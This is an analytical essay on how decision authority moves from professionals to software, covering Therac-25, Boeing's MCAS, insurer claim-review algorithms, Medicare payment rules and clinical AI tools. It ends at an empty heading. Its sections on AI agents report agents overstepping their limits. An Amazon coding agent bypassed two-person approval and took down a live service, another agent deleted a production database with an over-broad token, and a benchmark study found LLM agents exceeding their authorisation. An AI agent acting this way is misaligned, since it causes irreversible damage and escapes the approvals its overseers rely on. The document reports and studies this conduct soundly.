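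Software can also take over a protection that a separate device used to provide. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government documents.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Electron treatment used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. X-ray treatment needed a beam with about 100 times the current, because the metal cone that evened out the beam also absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the magnets or the cone into place. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

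AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against such errors. That machine could work without its computer, which only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the older safety hardware. Software checks replaced many of the interlocks, including those that confirmed the turntable's position.

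The Therac-20 contained the same software error that later contributed to deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. The error injured nobody on the Therac-20 because the machine's interlocks limited the consequences, and users learned of it only after the Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so a program that has caused no injuries in one machine can be dangerous in another.

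Suppose, for illustration, that the software sets up a dangerous beam once in 100,000 treatments, and an independent hardware interlock fails to stop it once in 1,000 times. Patients then receive an overdose once in 100 million treatments. Removing the interlock raises the rate to once in 100,000, even though the software is as reliable as before. The software now has final control over a setup that the hardware could previously block.

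AECL's 1983 safety analysis could not have revealed this change because it excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion without justifying the figure.

Operators could still catch errors, but AECL had weakened that check too. Operators originally set up the machine by hand and then typed the treatment data at a console, and the software compared the two. After they complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the data by pressing the return key instead of retyping it, a change made before the first machine was installed. Copying would reproduce any setup mistake, so the comparison would still find a match. Leveson and Turner write that this change played a part in several accidents, though they regard the user interface as a side issue overall.

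When the machine detected certain faults, it paused, and the operator could resume by pressing the "P" key, up to five times. At one clinic, operators saw up to 40 low-dose faults on some days. The error messages were cryptic, and the manual didn't explain them. On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine paused during a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key, as was normal practice, and did so four times before the machine shut down completely. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a typical single treatment.

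AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. Canada's radiation regulator asked the company to make the machine shut down fully after a dose fault, which would have removed the option of pressing "P". AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, and the regulator and the clinic's lawyer requested one, but AECL did not install it at the time. Four more overdoses followed, at Tyler and at Yakima in Washington State, before a 1987 recall added hardware safeguards against software errors.

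Leveson and Turner object to blaming the accidents only on a software bug, since the next accident is likely to involve a different bug. They recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later engineers don't undo them by accident. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that where manufacturers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may fail at the same time as the program it is supposed to check, and then the multiplication in the example above no longer holds.

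### How MCAS grew

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. According to Good Morning America, Boeing added it because the aircraft's heavier, repositioned engines could make the nose point too far up in certain circumstances. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent incorrect data to MCAS, which repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to regain height.

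The House Transportation Committee of the US Congress published its investigation in September 2020. It found that the function had grown during development while Boeing kept describing it as a minor addition:

- In 2013 Boeing employees described MCAS as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. The committee concluded that Boeing wanted to avoid closer scrutiny by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and extra pilot training, as Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* recounts.
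- In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it also worked at low speeds. According to AirInsight, Boeing did not re-evaluate the redesigned system.
- Hours after the redesign received approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed.

Boeing also never classified MCAS as critical to safety. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and an alert was supposed to warn the crew when the two readings differed. The alert didn't work on most of the fleet, and the committee found that Boeing had failed to disclose this.

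The pilots remained formally in command, but they could hardly overrule a function they had never heard of. During development, Boeing learned that pilots might not quickly diagnose an MCAS malfunction, but it changed neither the design nor the training, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The US accident investigators found that both crews faced a barrage of alarms, which probably added to the confusion.

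The FAA approved the change to the manual, but an authorised transfer also has to be open, and this one wasn't open to the pilots whose authority it reduced. The FAA also may not have understood the change well, given how Boeing had presented the function. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* notes that Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so its judgements about motive deserve more caution than its dates. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) summarises the report's more general finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

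### Permissions that outlive their purpose

Boeing's engineers had to redesign MCAS to expand its role. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as databases and email, can take on a larger role without a redesign if it has permissions that someone granted for another purpose.

In December 2025 an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, assigned Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case and argues that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions. Amazon tightened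 its review requirements only after the outage.

A hospital could have the same problem if it let an agent work under a pharmacist's login. The agent could then verify orders, and the record would show that a pharmacist had verified them.

Permissions can also be broader than the person granting them realises. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that found an access token issued for managing internet domains. The token also allowed its holder to destroy live data, and the agent used it to delete a company's production database and backups in about nine seconds.

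To find out how often different kinds of failure are reported, the researchers searched two public databases of AI incidents with a combined 3,754 records. They looked for names of agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates and checking the rest against news reports, they had 695 incidents. They sorted these into 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to several. Two researchers independently coded 139 incidents, and their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the types, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

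In 44 of the 695 incidents (6%), they found overextended delegated authority, meaning that permissions or decisions delegated for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. The agent was working largely on its own in 28 of the 44, and a user was involved at each step in the other 16. In one of those 16, Microsoft Copilot could still retrieve cached content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

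Overextension appears in 12% of the incidents with highly autonomous agents (28 of 242) and 4% of the others (16 of 453). Wang and colleagues rightly decline to infer a threefold difference in risk from these figures. The databases contain what journalists and others chose to report, and an agent that takes down a cloud service attracts more attention than one that reads an old file. In addition, 23 of 280 sampled records that the search had passed over belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed about 230 incidents overall.

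### Agents that exceed their authority during a task

An agent's permissions usually allow more than its task requires. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents stay within what the task requires when nobody is trying to trick them. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer. The agent has all the contact details it needs, but it also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

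The researchers built 648 tasks of this kind in simulated environments. They designed each one with a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut the agent isn't authorised to take. An agent could drift by accessing too much data, using a forbidden tool, expanding the task or carrying on after it should have stopped. A fixed rule detected these violations, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task. The study covered 13 models and 25,207 runs. The table gives the results for six of the models.

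| Model | Completed the task | Crossed a boundary | Completed it without crossing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also crossed the most boundaries. This is partly because a model that does very little has few chances to overstep. Llama-4-Maverick, for example, rarely crossed a boundary but also rarely finished a task. Among the models that completed more than 90% of tasks, the share of runs with a violation still ranged from 43% to 61%, so competence alone doesn't determine how often a model oversteps. A weaker model, Ministral-3-14B, completed the most tasks within its authority.

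The agents mostly didn't need to overstep, since on 86% of the tasks at least one of eight models finished without a violation. The most common violation was collecting too much data, typically early in the task. Later on, the agents tended to expand the task or continue too long. Having the agent plan before acting cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's violations from 61% to 8% of runs, but its success rate in runs without violations fell from 94% to 23%.

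There are good reasons to read the violation rates cautiously. Cao and colleagues selected tasks that tempt agents, keeping a task only if agents crossed a boundary in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B later had the highest violation rate of all 13 models, perhaps partly because it had performed half of those trial runs. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. Some boundaries also rest on unwritten professional norms. A human assistant might well read a customer's history before writing to him, and some managers would expect it.

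Cao and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, not an estimate of how often drift happens in ordinary use. Its seven subject areas don't include health care or industrial control. A hospital or plant therefore can't use the results to estimate how often an agent would exceed its authority. The results are still a reason not to assume that a more capable agent will stay within its authority.

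### From drafting to acting in clinical software

Clinical software has begun to gain similar abilities. According to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, "Chart with Art", a tool from the record-system maker Epic, can query clinical data on its own and fill in sets of orders in advance. The paper also describes programs that send treatment approval requests to insurers without anyone triggering them, and inbox tools that sort patients' messages, draft replies and in some configurations send them.

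The guide gives no source for these examples and doesn't trace how any one product changed between versions, so it is weak evidence that updates turned a particular drafting tool into one that acts. The inbox tools do show how easily that could happen. A clinician who edits and sends every draft decides what the patient reads. If an update lets the software choose which staff member sees a message, the software also influences who decides. Once someone turns on automatic sending, the clinician may learn of a reply only after the patient has read it. On the ten-level scale of automation, the tool has gone from suggesting an action to acting and then informing the human, though each step may have looked like a small convenience.

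An agent may also take on a new task without any change to its settings. The guide gives the hypothetical example of an inbox program authorized only to route messages. The program infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. A busy clinician might find the draft helpful. But if she starts relying on the program to identify which results need follow-up, she has given it a job that the hospital never approved.

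According to the guide, many institutions have introduced inbox tools and insurance assistants without formally classifying them as systems that act. It attributes this mostly to hospitals expanding pilot projects before updating their rules, not to a deliberate decision. The committee that approved a drafting tool at such a hospital may still believe the tool only writes drafts.

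## How do money, staffing and liability change who decides?

An employer can hand decisions to software without changing a rule or a setting, such as the one that lets an inbox tool answer patients on its own. It can penalise staff who disagree with the software too often, or cut the posts of the people who had time to check it. Whoever pays for the work can also reward one answer more than another. Professionals then keep the formal right to decide but find it harder to use.

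Some of the most detailed evidence comes from US health insurance, where journalists have obtained internal documents and interviewed former staff.

### Refusals signed in batches

US insurers pay only for care they consider medically necessary, and a refusal on those grounds usually needs approval from a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described how the insurer Cigna handled this step. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compared each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company accepted a given test or treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went for refusal to a medical director, who could sign many refusals at once without opening the patients' files.

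Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At four minutes per claim, the work would have taken 20,000 hours. The doctors had the formal right to refuse or pay, but whoever wrote the list had most of the real authority, much like the pharmacists who set the dosage rules in Shanghai.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost tests. It also said that the reviews came after treatment and so denied nobody care. These are fair points about harm, although a patient may have to pay for a test already done. But Cigna's reply doesn't address the complaint that the doctors weren't deciding anything. Cigna could have argued openly that a list is enough to decide claims for cheap tests without a doctor, but it would then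 have had to defend the list without a doctor's signature.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, including claims based on plan documents that promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity.

### A target of 1%

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to run Medicare Advantage plans. An insurer therefore keeps more money when a member leaves a nursing home sooner. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing her with earlier patients.

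Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the health news outlet STAT that naviHealth's managers had set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, down from 3%. Former employees told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

Suppose a case manager looks after 15 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 255 days in total. If the target applies to her whole caseload, she can allow between two and three extra days in total. She may still disagree with any single prediction, but if one patient gets an infection and needs another week, she will miss her target unless others go home early.

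UnitedHealth said that it used the tool only as a guide to the care a patient might need, not to make coverage decisions, which it based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Both descriptions could be accurate. A company can treat a prediction as guidance in its written policy while setting a performance target that discourages staff from departing from it, and the staff will probably pay more attention to the target.

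Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of members appeal. On those figures, 1,000 refusals would lead to two appeals, far too few and too unusual to show how many of the other 998 refusals were wrong. Federal inspectors who sampled refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019 found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's rules. That figure covers many insurers and kinds of care, so it isn't an error rate for nH Predict either, but it avoids the bias of counting only appeals.

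A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing fits the families' account, but it can't separate the effect of the software from that of a stricter policy.

In February 2025 the judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two claims about the insurance contract proceed, since plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Both lawsuits therefore turn partly on an authority boundary that the insurer itself put in writing. Neither ruling established that the insurer had broken its promise, only that the plaintiffs could try to prove it. (Some states have since passed laws on the use of software in refusals.)

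### Medicare pays reviewers a share of the savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval before treatment. In January 2026 the Medicare agency, CMS, began a six-year experiment called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for approval of selected services, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. If a provider doesn't request approval in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

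The software may support an approval, but an appropriately licensed clinician must make any decision not to pay. CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for quality. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like.

Let *s* be the company's share, *C* the price of the service and *q* the probability that the provider eventually gets a refusal reversed. Before any adjustment for quality, a refusal is worth

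s·C·(1 − q)

to the company, and an approval is worth nothing. With a share of 15%, a $10,000 implant and a 10% chance of reversal, the refusal is worth $1,350. If half of all refusals were reversed, it would still be worth $750. The quality adjustment has to outweigh this sum in doubtful cases, or the company does better by refusing. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The clinician who signs the refusal works for the company or under contract to it. Cigna's refusals also carried a doctor's signature, so requiring a signature offers little protection by itself. The protection depends largely on how many cases the clinician has to sign in an hour and whether anyone penalizes her for approvals.

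There is a serious case for the reviews themselves. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes outside hospitals rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and CMS attributes much of this to abuse. If a large share of requests are improper, a high refusal rate may be correct. Providers also have a financial interest, because they are paid for the treatment they request. WISeR has one financially interested party check another, which may work better than letting either decide alone, provided the review doesn't delay the patient's care too long. CMS has excluded emergency services because of the risk of delay.

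### A drug maker pays for an alert

Payment can also influence software before any professional sees its output. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors' offices a free electronic record system and earned money from drug companies and others. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US Department of Justice.

Practice Fusion admitted soliciting nearly $1 million from an opioid maker, which press reports identified as Purdue Pharma, in return for an alert about pain. The alert, which ran from 2016 until 2019, prompted doctors to assess and record a patient's pain and then offered treatment options that included extended-release opioids. According to the Department of Justice, Practice Fusion let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind such alerts, set the conditions that triggered them and in some cases draft the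 wording. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020 to charges that included paying kickbacks to Practice Fusion.

A doctor could dismiss the pain alert, and she signed every prescription herself. She had no way of knowing that a drug maker's marketing staff had helped decide when the alert appeared. She might have been suspicious of the same advice from a sales representative, but in the record it looked like any other clinical reminder. The drug maker had paid for influence over the alert's rules, and no hospital committee or medical society was entitled to sell that influence on doctors' behalf.

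The prosecution relied on a law against kickbacks, which applied because another company had paid the vendor under an agreement between the two. A vendor that sells both a record system and an add-on product could set the system's defaults to favour its own product without taking payment from anyone.

### Separate payment for software

Medicare has also been deciding how to pay hospitals for software that analyses scans and test results. In July 2026 CMS proposed an interim policy for what it calls "software as a medical service". Auble (2026), in *CMS Proposes an Interim Payment Policy for Software as a Medical Service*, explains that payment is difficult to set because Medicare's outpatient rates mostly reflect the material resources a service uses, whereas the cost of an algorithm hardly changes with the number of patients.

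CMS proposed to put 36 billing codes in the new category and move 21 of them into payment groups for new technologies, at roughly their 2026 rates. Hospitals would receive a separate payment for each analysis. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls this arrangement a "holding pen" because CMS has not yet chosen a permanent method. McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways* describes a companion proposal that would remove algorithm-only laboratory services from the laboratory fee schedule.

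CMS released the final outpatient rule on 4 November 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026). *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that CMS softened the changes hospitals had opposed but left them largely intact. This doesn't establish whether the software provisions survived, so the incentives are clear only for the July version.

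The way a hospital buys the software matters here. Suppose Medicare pays $300 per analysis:

| Contract with the vendor | Cost of one more analysis | Hospital's gain from one more analysis |
|---|---|---|
| $250 per use | $250 | $50 |
| $200,000 a year, unlimited use | almost nothing | almost $300 |

With the subscription, the hospital covers its costs after 667 analyses and then gains nearly $300 from each further one. It therefore has a reason to run the software on every eligible scan, even when a physician wouldn't have asked for it. It could also run several programs on the same scan. Auble notes that CMS sought comments on this problem and asked whether it should reduce the payment when several software codes appear on one claim. At Medicare's usual discount of half for each additional procedure, three $300 analyses would bring in $600 instead of $900.

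The July proposal would mainly encourage hospitals to run software more often. It wouldn't oblige anyone to follow the results, and a radiologist could reject every output at no cost to the hospital. But if the software runs on every scan by default, the physician no longer really decides when it is useful, and she has more outputs to check for no extra pay. A vendor paid per analysis would also have little reason to help hospitals find the patients who don't need one.

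Medicare pays extra for some software in inpatient care. ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* reports a maximum add-on of $137.53 per case in fiscal year 2027 for a program that flags potentially urgent findings on CT scans. Such add-ons normally cover at most 65% of a technology's cost, which would imply that the program costs about $212 per case. A hospital that pays the remaining third has less reason to overuse the program than one that has an unlimited subscription and receives full payment for each use.

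Payment rules can also protect human involvement. Some practices bill Medicare for monitoring patients at home through connected devices but leave the work to an outside company. National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* (2026) reports that from 2027 the monitoring must begin with a visit to the billing practitioner. From 2029 Medicare will pay only if the practice's own employees do the clinical work, though practices may still buy the devices and software from outside vendors. CMS also requires the practitioner to remain meaningfully involved. The rule can't guarantee attention, since an employee may be as hurried as a contractor, but the practice that bills for the monitoring will at least employ the people doing it.

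### What nurses say about predictive tools

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a disagreement over a sepsis alert. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the record system flagged a newly arrived patient. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure instead.

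Formally, the alert was only a prediction, but it became something close to an order because a protocol attached a treatment to it and a senior colleague enforced the protocol. Hart could refuse only by disobeying that colleague in front of others, and it was luck that a physician was within earshot. The hospital wouldn't comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

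Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to assess each one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams and that it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. If Mitchell's estimate is right, the alerts are quite accurate compared with the drug warnings in Birmingham. But he must respond to each one without being given extra time, so the alerts determine which patient he sees next.

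In some places, nurses' objections have influenced hospitals' decisions. UC Davis Health tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a cancer ward in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to demand a discussion with managers before the rollout. She told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses usually noticed a deteriorating patient first. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The hospital had run the sensor alongside its old monitors, so it could compare them and go back.

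American Nurse reports that the head of the union National Nurses United made a broader claim at a US Senate forum, that health systems were using AI to "outsource, devalue, deskill, and automate" nursing. Nurses also protested at a Kaiser hospital in April 2024. Unions have jobs to defend, and journalists tend to hear from the nurses who are unhappiest with a tool. These accounts are good evidence that an alert can become an order in practice, but they don't establish how often this happens.

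### Staffing that assumes the software works

Some vendors have advertised their products as cheaper labour. Hippocratic AI at first promoted its AI assistants at $9 an hour, compared with about $40 for a registered nurse, according to IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. It later dropped the comparison. A hospital that buys on this basis gets its money back only if it employs fewer nurses or avoids hiring more.

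Suppose a hospital pharmacy reviews 600 orders a day at four minutes each. That takes 40 hours, or five pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. The hospital then lets software clear 70% of the orders, which leaves 180 orders, or 12 hours of work, and cuts the team to two. A year later the chief pharmacist finds that the software misses a certain kind of error. She still has the right to switch the software off, but then the two pharmacists would have 40 hours of work a day and only 16 hours to do it. She will probably leave it on and ask for a fix.

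The hospital has made the software indispensable without changing any rule about who may overrule it. The committee that approved the budget may never have discussed how this would affect authority.

### The moral crumple zone

A person who has lost control may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. She argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and their understanding of the aircraft.

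The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash fits the idea fairly well. Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay and its managers had removed the second operator, but only the remaining operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

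But her own inattention also contributed to the crash. Elish's idea can be stretched to excuse anyone who works with a machine. It applies best when a careful person in the same position, with the same information and time, couldn't have prevented the harm. By that standard, the operator was partly to blame and partly a crumple zone, and the court could punish her only for her own share of the blame.

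Expecting blame can also change how professionals decide. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI program had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if she had used no AI and 50% if the AI had missed it too. The participants read only a short description of the case, so a real jury might decide differently. Still, a radiologist who knows of such results has a reason to act on flags she thinks are wrong, because an unnecessary further scan is much less likely to end in a lawsuit than a missed bleed. She makes the final decision on each scan but takes on extra legal risk whenever she contradicts the software. Product liability law may move some of that risk to the manufacturer.

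Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, but few patients appealed, and the rest bore the cost. A professional's signature can make a decision look like her own without exposing her to much blame, and she then has little reason to ask for more time.

### Shortages and delay

Software may be the better option where the alternative is no check or a very late one. Berlin and Murphy write in *Transparency and trust for AI in nursing*, published by the consultancy McKinsey, that US health care organisations have turned to AI because of persistent staff shortages and sicker patients. A nurse with too many patients already has little real authority over their care, because she can't examine them all properly. If software does her paperwork, she might regain some of that authority.

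Software can also shorten a wait without taking over the decision. Suppose 40 CT scans are waiting for one radiologist, who needs six minutes for each. A patient with an unsuspected bleed will wait two hours on average. A program that moves suspicious scans to the front could reduce this to a few minutes, and the radiologist would still read all 40. Urgent patients whom the program misses would wait longer, because others would move ahead of them, but the extra delay is small if the program is reasonably accurate and raises few false alarms.

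Measured savings in staff time are smaller than advertised. Programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes save clinicians between almost nothing and 22 minutes a day, according to the studies that Scientific American cites. Even the top figure is less than 5% of an eight-hour day. Many clinicians like these programs because they can look at the patient instead of the keyboard, but that benefit doesn't justify cutting many posts.

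At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya phones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions. The director of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. A nurse at the hospital told the city council that nurses still have to check its work. If checking takes three of those nine hours, the unit has gained six, which it can use for patient care or cut from the budget. If it cuts all nine from the rota, nurses will still have to do the checking but will have no scheduled time for it.

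## When is it right to give software more authority?

Requiring a professional to approve every decision takes time, and the professional can add errors by rejecting correct recommendations. If a patient waits two weeks for a doctor to renew a blood pressure drug that a program could have renewed safely in minutes, the approval rule may do more harm than good. Those entitled to change the rule then have a reason to do so openly. But they need evidence that patients will be at least as well off afterwards, which is hard to gather while the old rule is still in force.

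### What the human step costs

Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, made this argument to the state of Utah. It wrote in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Its founders claim that 125,000 people a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. He includes drug prices among these difficulties, so faster renewals would solve only part of that 30%.

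Professionals can also make good advice worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI alone, but adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

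Studies of medical diagnosis have found similar results. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested a language model and 20 clinicians on 302 difficult published cases. The model alone included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for clinicians who used the model and 44% for clinicians who used a search engine. In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviewed, physicians who used the model also scored well below the model alone.

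These experiments favour the software, because someone had already written down everything relevant to the case. On a ward, the physician may know something that isn't in the record, such as that the patient has stopped eating. The results are a good argument for delegating tasks where the record contains all the useful information, but a much weaker one for delegating other tasks.

### The MASAI trial

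Some of the best evidence for moving authority to software comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or software-supported reading. In the software-supported group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

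| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are found between one screening and the next, so they include cancers that the radiologists missed. The researchers set out to show that the new arrangement would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so they met that test but did not prove an improvement. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

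In this trial, the software decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. It could not clear a woman by itself, and the results don't show that it should be allowed to. Some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed the women, and the trial hasn't shown whether fewer of them die. It is also too early to know whether a radiologist who reads thousands of low-scoring mammograms alone will keep looking as carefully. But the trial tested much more than whether radiologists agreed with the software, because it compared the new arrangement with the existing one and counted cancers that appeared later.

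### Deciding what to delegate

A simple calculation shows when a review is worth keeping. Let *p* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she spoils. If every wrong decision does the same harm *H*, and the delay from reviewing a case does harm *K*, the review helps only if

p·c·H > (1 − p)·f·H + K

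Suppose the software decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct decisions fixes 100 cases and spoils 98. Even a short delay would make her review a net loss. If she corrects 80% of the errors and spoils 0.2% of the correct decisions, she fixes 160 cases and spoils about 20, and the review is probably worth the wait. The software is equally accurate in both examples, so knowing its accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to remove the reviewer.

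Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who separated the four functions that designers can automate, also proposed a way to choose how much to automate. The designer first asks how automation would affect the person's workload, awareness, vigilance and skills, and then how reliable it is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. They advised against highly automating decisions when the system is imperfect and its errors would have serious consequences.

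It may also be better to give each case either to the software or to a professional working without it than to have both work on the same case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, concluded from an experiment with radiologists that this would usually be the best policy, because radiologists made poor use of the AI's predictions. Dividing cases this way requires knowing in advance which ones suit the software, and someone has to be responsible for the rule that assigns them.

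A more cautious approach is to increase the software's authority in steps. Each step has a stage gate, a condition that must be met before the software gets more authority or less supervision. Doctors' training is similar. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah slide presentation to the state's medical board, lists a "digital residency" under state monitoring as one possible model for licensing AI. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for licensing, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

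The comparison with a resident is imperfect because a company can replace or retune its program the day after it passes, while a resident's judgement doesn't change overnight. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where reviewers found it too cautious. The company's agreement with the state doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after such a change.

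### Utah's prescribing pilots

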